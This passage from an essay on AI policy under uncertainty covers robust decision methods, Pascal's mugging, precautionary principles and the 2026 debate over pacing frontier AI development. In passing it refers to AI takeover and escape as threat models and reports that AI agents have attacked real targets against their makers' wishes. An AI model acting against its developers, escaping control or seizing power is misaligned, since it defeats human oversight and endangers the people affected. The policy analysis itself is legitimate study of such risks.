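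Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that satisficing avoids this in the same way as approval voting. When voters can name only a favourite, a candidate most of them strongly dislike may win because the others split the vote. Letting voters approve every candidate they find acceptable makes a broadly supported candidate more likely to win. Similarly, satisficing counts a policy as acceptable in every future where it does well enough, even if another policy does slightly better there. This is a reason to prefer going slowly in the regret example, since going slowly is acceptable in both cases, even though it is not the best policy in either.

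There is little direct evidence that the method leads to better long-term decisions, because it dates from around 2000 and the policies it is meant for play out over generations. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, existing evaluations cover how people use the tools and what they think of them. People therefore have to judge the method mainly by its reasoning, as they do the older rules.

### Uses in AI policy

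Several writers have proposed using these methods for AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them, because preparing for the two or three most likely scenarios is often futile. *Rebooting AI Governance* makes a similar case, partly because AI's effects depend on society as well as the technology.

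Most work so far has been less formal. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises about artificial general intelligence, reports that his team ran 52 two-hour sessions with policymakers, researchers and people from industry, using nine crisis scenarios. The aim was "not prediction but preparedness". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario, run four times, in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a robot insurgency. Such exercises can show, for example, that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, but nine scenarios are far too few to map the conditions in which a policy fails.

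Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, come closer to recommending a robust policy. They advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as it can. They don't offer this as a way to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down. The advice is sensible if nobody knows which future is coming, but it doesn't settle the hard cases, where proceeding may rule out stopping and halting may rule out leading.

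In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) held a meeting, which two members of Congress attended, on "no-regrets" actions that the US government could take to prepare for such systems. People normally use the term for an action that is worth taking whether or not the danger is real. Taken literally, it would mean the best available action in every case, and nothing in the table meets that standard. Better security at AI companies might qualify in the looser sense, because it would keep out ordinary thieves even if no system ever tried to escape. Governments should look for such actions first, since they don't need a decision rule to justify them. But these actions are likely to be small and cheap, and governments will still have to choose between proceeding, going slowly and halting.

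A full analysis of that choice would require a model of how policies lead to outcomes. Climate economists have several, built on physics and decades of data. Nobody has an equally well-tested model of what a very capable AI system would do. If the modellers share a mistaken assumption, every future they simulate will contain it. The method could still be useful for narrower questions, such as which export controls on chips would keep working if training became much cheaper.

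### A tiny chance of a vast loss

Expected value has the opposite fault to ignoring small probabilities, which is that a tiny one can decide everything if the stakes are large enough. If the payoff for proceeding in the dangerous case is −*L* instead of −1,000, proceeding is better than going slowly only if

*p* < 40 / (*L* − 60)

The threshold is 4.3% when *L* is 1,000 and about 0.004% when *L* is a million. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live could set *L* at a quadrillion, which would lower the threshold to about four in 100 trillion. Nobody can show that the danger is less likely than that, so the size of the loss would decide the matter regardless of the evidence.

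Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill a number of people too large to write out with all the atoms in the universe. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but a few symbols can express an enormous number, so the mugger can raise the stakes much faster than any reasonable person's doubts will grow. Yudkowsky worried about an AI system that multiplied probabilities by values without the human instinct to dismiss the mugger.

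In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger offers a reward instead. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. He hands over his wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one.

Under minimax regret, which doesn't use probabilities, Pascal should still pay the mugger. If the mugger might be telling the truth, Pascal's regret could be almost 1,000 quadrillion days for refusing but at most one day for paying. Under any of these rules, he can avoid paying by leaving the mugger's story out of the table, but he needs a good reason to do that.

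One reason is that the opposite story is just as likely. Several of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the stranger might kill all those people *because* he got the money. This is Hansson's test of alternative effects, and it works for a decision-maker who treats the two stories as equally plausible. But for one who calculates expected value exactly, even a slight difference in probability between the stories, multiplied by the vast number of people, still outweighs everything else.

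Another remedy is to ignore any probability below some level, such as one in a million. But small risks add up. If 10,000 new chemicals each had an independent one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator who ignored each of them would accept a total risk of about 0.5%.

A third option is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. If no loss can count for more than 10,000, the threshold for proceeding never falls below about 0.4%. But near the limit, further harm hardly counts, so a disaster that killed twice as many people might be barely worse. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical of a limit on bad outcomes, since extra years of a bad life don't seem to get any less bad.

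According to Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", under which you should think a story less likely the more people it says depend on you, because hardly anybody can be in such a position. Yudkowsky objected that this could make people dismiss claims that are probable enough to take seriously. The objection matters for AI because, if the danger is real, the people now deciding how to respond have extraordinary influence over the future. Under the penalty, that influence would be a reason to doubt the danger is real, however good the technical evidence was.

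Others suggest trusting the calculation less. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), arguing that people can reasonably set formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results with huge values. Most people would treat the mugger this way. But without some account of when the theory fails, anyone can set it aside whenever they dislike the answer.

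Beckstead and Thomas show why every remedy has a drawback. In their story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the man's ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night. A theory of value must either tell him to take such long shots ("reckless"), tell him at some point to refuse an enormous gain because of a tiny extra risk ("timid"), or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

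The same choice arises for losses. On a reckless view, people should accept a grave and certain harm to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough catastrophe. A government that took this view might start a war to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction.

The comparison with Pascal's mugging is fair only when somebody argues that *any* chance of extinction, however small, justifies a particular policy. Most of the debate about AI concerns larger probabilities. A 1% to 10% chance of catastrophe is higher than the chance that an ordinary house will burn down this year, and people insure their houses.

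One way to tell the difference is to count only people alive today. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in 10,000. It saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, which is good value by most governments' standards. If the programme lowers the chance by only one in a trillion, it saves less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. Anyone who still wants to fund it for its effect on extinction has to count the trillions of people who might live later, and therefore has to explain which of the remedies they reject and why.

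## The precautionary principle applied to AI

Governments already have a *precautionary principle*, which calls for action against serious harm even when nobody can reliably say how likely it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators had often disregarded early warnings, such as those about asbestos, because nobody had yet proved a causal link. By the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. In 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators that small island states couldn't wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

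Versions of the principle differ in how much they demand. A weak version, in the Rio Declaration from a 1992 United Nations conference, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify how much anyone has to do. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998, is stronger. It says that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

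Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a government couldn't reject safety tests for AI merely because nobody has proved that a takeover would happen. The strong version would require a company to show that its model was safe before going ahead. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable system is safe, so a strict reading of the strong version would effectively ban such systems.

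Some people apply caution when they weigh the evidence rather than when they decide what to do. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. An assessor who does this shouldn't also apply a cautious decision rule. If she raises a 2% risk estimate to 10% to be safe and then plans for the worst case, she has counted her caution twice, and her readers can't tell how dangerous she thinks AI is.

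### Versions for catastrophes only

Stephen Gardiner's "core" precautionary principle of 2006 recommends maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case, only when four conditions hold. Three come from Rawls: probabilities are unreliable, the decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

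Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where a homeowner pays a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a loss she couldn't bear. *There is no core to precaution* argues that his principle doesn't match people's intuitions even in the central cases, and that no single rule could capture precaution. A rule can still be useful without covering every case, even if the paper is right about how people use the word "precaution".

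The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is one of the principle's best-known critics, but he makes an exception for catastrophes. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases, regulators might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. Druzin and colleagues point out that he also wants regulators to do this by the least costly means.

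A year later, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein gave two reasons for precaution that don't depend on the odds being unknown. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Both reasons would still apply if experts agreed on a rough probability for an AI catastrophe.

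### Whether AI meets the conditions

Estimates of the chance of takeover or extinction are unreliable enough to meet Gardiner's first condition. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that governments shouldn't use such figures supports the precautionary case, because anyone who accepts it can't also claim to know that the risk is negligible. However, the condition isn't met if a government trusts even a rough range of estimates.

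The second condition is the hardest for supporters of a ban to meet. Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, argues in Scientific American that shutting down AI development as a precaution would make sense only if people didn't care much about AI's benefits, which he says they do. He adds that the catastrophe is highly uncertain, but this is a weaker argument because the precautionary principle is meant for uncertain harms.

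AI's benefits could be very large. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But how much people would lose depends on the precaution. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use the present ones, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. People would therefore lose much less from a year's delay than from a permanent ban.

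The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the second condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. If extinction is one of these, it doesn't matter how much people want new medicines. But the same reasoning would forbid accepting a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction in return for curing every disease, a trade few people would refuse.

Extinction is unacceptable, and most people would say the same of an AI takeover. AI therefore meets the third condition, as long as a ban wouldn't simply drive the work into secret laboratories.

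How realistic the threat is depends on the catastrophe. An AI-assisted attack that kills millions meets the fourth condition, given what biologists know about past pandemics. Extinction is still a case to investigate, because nobody has shown that every step leading to it would happen. Takeover is in between, because AI agents have already attacked real targets against their makers' wishes, but none has come close to gaining control that people couldn't take back.

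Whether Gardiner's principle applies therefore depends on the choice being considered. If a company can either release a model now or spend three months on tests that would probably reveal a serious danger, it loses little by testing, and all four conditions may hold. If the choice is between developing AI and banning it permanently, the second condition fails and the principle does not apply.

### Whether governments have a legal duty to regulate

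Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that began with the environment but now extends to public health, through treaties such as those on chemicals and biotechnology. They think AI meets the Rio Declaration's test of a threat of serious or irreversible damage because so many leading researchers are alarmed. They link the principle to the right to life because people can take human rights complaints to existing courts. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the principle when it ruled against Romania for failing to seriously evaluate certain industrial risks and to inform the public.

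Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their position are controversial. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues also want AI developers to carry the burden of proof, since developers know most about their own systems. But in 2010 the International Court of Justice said that taking a precautionary approach doesn't automatically reverse that burden.

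Druzin and colleagues also start from the claim that the risk is "non-zero". This is true of almost any danger, so on its own it supports only a mere-possibility argument. They cite a ruling from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that sets a better standard, "plausible indications of potential risks". The attacks by AI agents meet this standard for serious harm, but much less clearly for extinction.

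Such a duty might not demand much. The Rio Declaration mentions only cost-effective measures, and several of the rulings require governments to assess a danger, inform the public or cooperate with their neighbours. A similar duty could oblige a government to test AI models and report incidents, but probably not to ban them. The principle has stronger legal support as a defence of regulation than as a duty to regulate. If another country challenged restrictions on a dangerous model under trade law, a government could cite a World Trade Organization ruling that allows governments to rely on respected scientists even when they are in the minority.

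### When no single step is dangerous enough

Vredenburgh finds a difficulty that better evidence wouldn't remove. The principle forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm, but it doesn't specify how many decisions to judge together. Suppose a government's limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI model adds an independent 0.05% chance. Judged together, 100 models exceed the limit, with a total chance of about 4.9%, but each passes easily if officials judge them one at a time. Since each model also brings large benefits, Vredenburgh thinks the principle would then probably require its development.

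The problem is most obvious for accumulative risk. Vredenburgh compares it to banking, where decades of deregulation led banks to hold less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so shortages didn't prompt stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. She therefore recommends testing how well society would withstand shocks from AI, much as central banks stress-test banks.

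She doubts that politicians will choose to judge the decisions together, given their record on climate change. Waiting for an accident to change their minds isn't much better. The accident would have to be bad enough to prompt a ban but not so bad that it threatened humanity. And a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using the victims as a means to an end.

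Cappelen and colleagues agree with her about the politics, and add that a European ban would achieve little if the United States and China kept developing AI. But for two reasons, they think someone who applied the principle ideally would ban AI development at some point.

The first reason is that today's decisions affect later ones. AI becomes harder to give up as more of society depends on it. Suppose another year of development adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk directly, but raises the chance that somebody later builds a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe from 50% to 55%. The indirect effect adds another 0.5 points, five times the direct effect. The second reason is that a steadily rising risk will eventually cross the limit, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

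Counting indirect effects is an improvement, but in this example the total for the year is 0.6%, still below the government's limit. The second reason works only if officials keep a running total, and Vredenburgh says the principle leaves open whether they should. She also thinks the limit is probably vague, so adding one more model never seems to cross it.

When the boundary between safe and dangerous is vague, governments usually set a precise limit. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is useful even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that speed. For AI, a government could cap the cumulative risk from successive models, or list the abilities at which development must stop until safeguards are ready. It would have to set the limit well before AI became too deeply embedded to remove.

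### The dangers of caution

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Developing AI might end in a takeover, but stopping could prevent the development of drugs that would save lives, or let a less careful rival take the lead.

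Slowing AI development could lead to many deaths by delaying cures. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, and a slowdown postpones this by one year. Counting only people alive today, the slowdown would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay lost. Someone who puts the risk at several per cent might well expect a year of safety work to achieve that, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not. Lost cures don't threaten the species, so a precautionary principle that covers only extinction would not count them against a slowdown. A principle that covers every disaster that kills millions could forbid both slowing down and going ahead, because either could lead to such a disaster.

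A careless rival is a more serious problem for the principle, because the worst outcome of stopping is then as bad as that of carrying on. The assessor has to ask how realistic this is for the particular slowdown proposed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Nobody has tried this, so the estimate is uncertain, and it is less reassuring about a slowdown lasting years.

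The weak version survives the objection because it forbids nothing, but this also means that it settles little. The strong version fails if people apply it evenly, because supporters of a ban would have to prove that the ban was safe. Gardiner's and Sunstein's versions survive where one option has a clearly better worst case than the others, or where the worst cases on one side aren't realistic. Particular precautions, such as testing a model before release, meet one of these conditions more often than a permanent ban does. Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster, but he objects to trying to be cautious about everything.

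Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience instead of tight restrictions on who can build powerful AI. Governments would prepare society to withstand and recover from harm. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and so create single points of failure. Vermeer's recommendations partly overlap with theirs. He would improve pandemic surveillance, reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict greenhouse gases and invest in AI safety research.

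Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be harmless, and they carry few risks of their own. Resilience protects well against a terrorist with a pathogen but much less completely against AI takeover, because people by definition couldn't recover from one. Stronger defences would still make a takeover attempt less likely to succeed, but they take time to build, which a slowdown could provide.

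### The debate about pacing AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, with "a real risk" that AI's abilities would then outgrow people's capacity to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, because society may need "the option to buy time", but they didn't call for an immediate slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a specified level of ability is developed in a given country or worldwide.

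This is precaution in the weak sense. The signatories need only assume that the danger is realistic, and preparing for a slowdown is far less burdensome than imposing one.

Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. In his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the right choices can make the risks "very small". But he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because of another worst case, in which authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

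According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a much more capable new model to develop later ones, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the Wingspread burden of proof but applies only to the most advanced systems. The thresholds could also provide the trigger that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. But Amodei gives no figures for them, so his proposal doesn't yet settle what level of danger is unacceptable.

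Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. A six-week delay is therefore unlikely to give China the lead, but it could put Anthropic behind its American competitors. This makes companies reluctant to slow down alone. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

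The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks Amodei's plan is far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to. His plan has the advantage of addressing the careless rival, but it assumes that the United States could restart in time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that good practice and moderate caution would be enough.

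Some opponents worry more about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. Both dangers are realistic, but voters and courts can usually correct a bad regulator, while extinction is irreversible. His first objection would be much stronger if officials could use AI to make their power permanent.

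China has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping chip export controls, which gives Chinese officials some reason for suspicion. Their suspicion matters little for a delay of a few weeks, but a slowdown as long as the one Lifland wants would probably need China's agreement.
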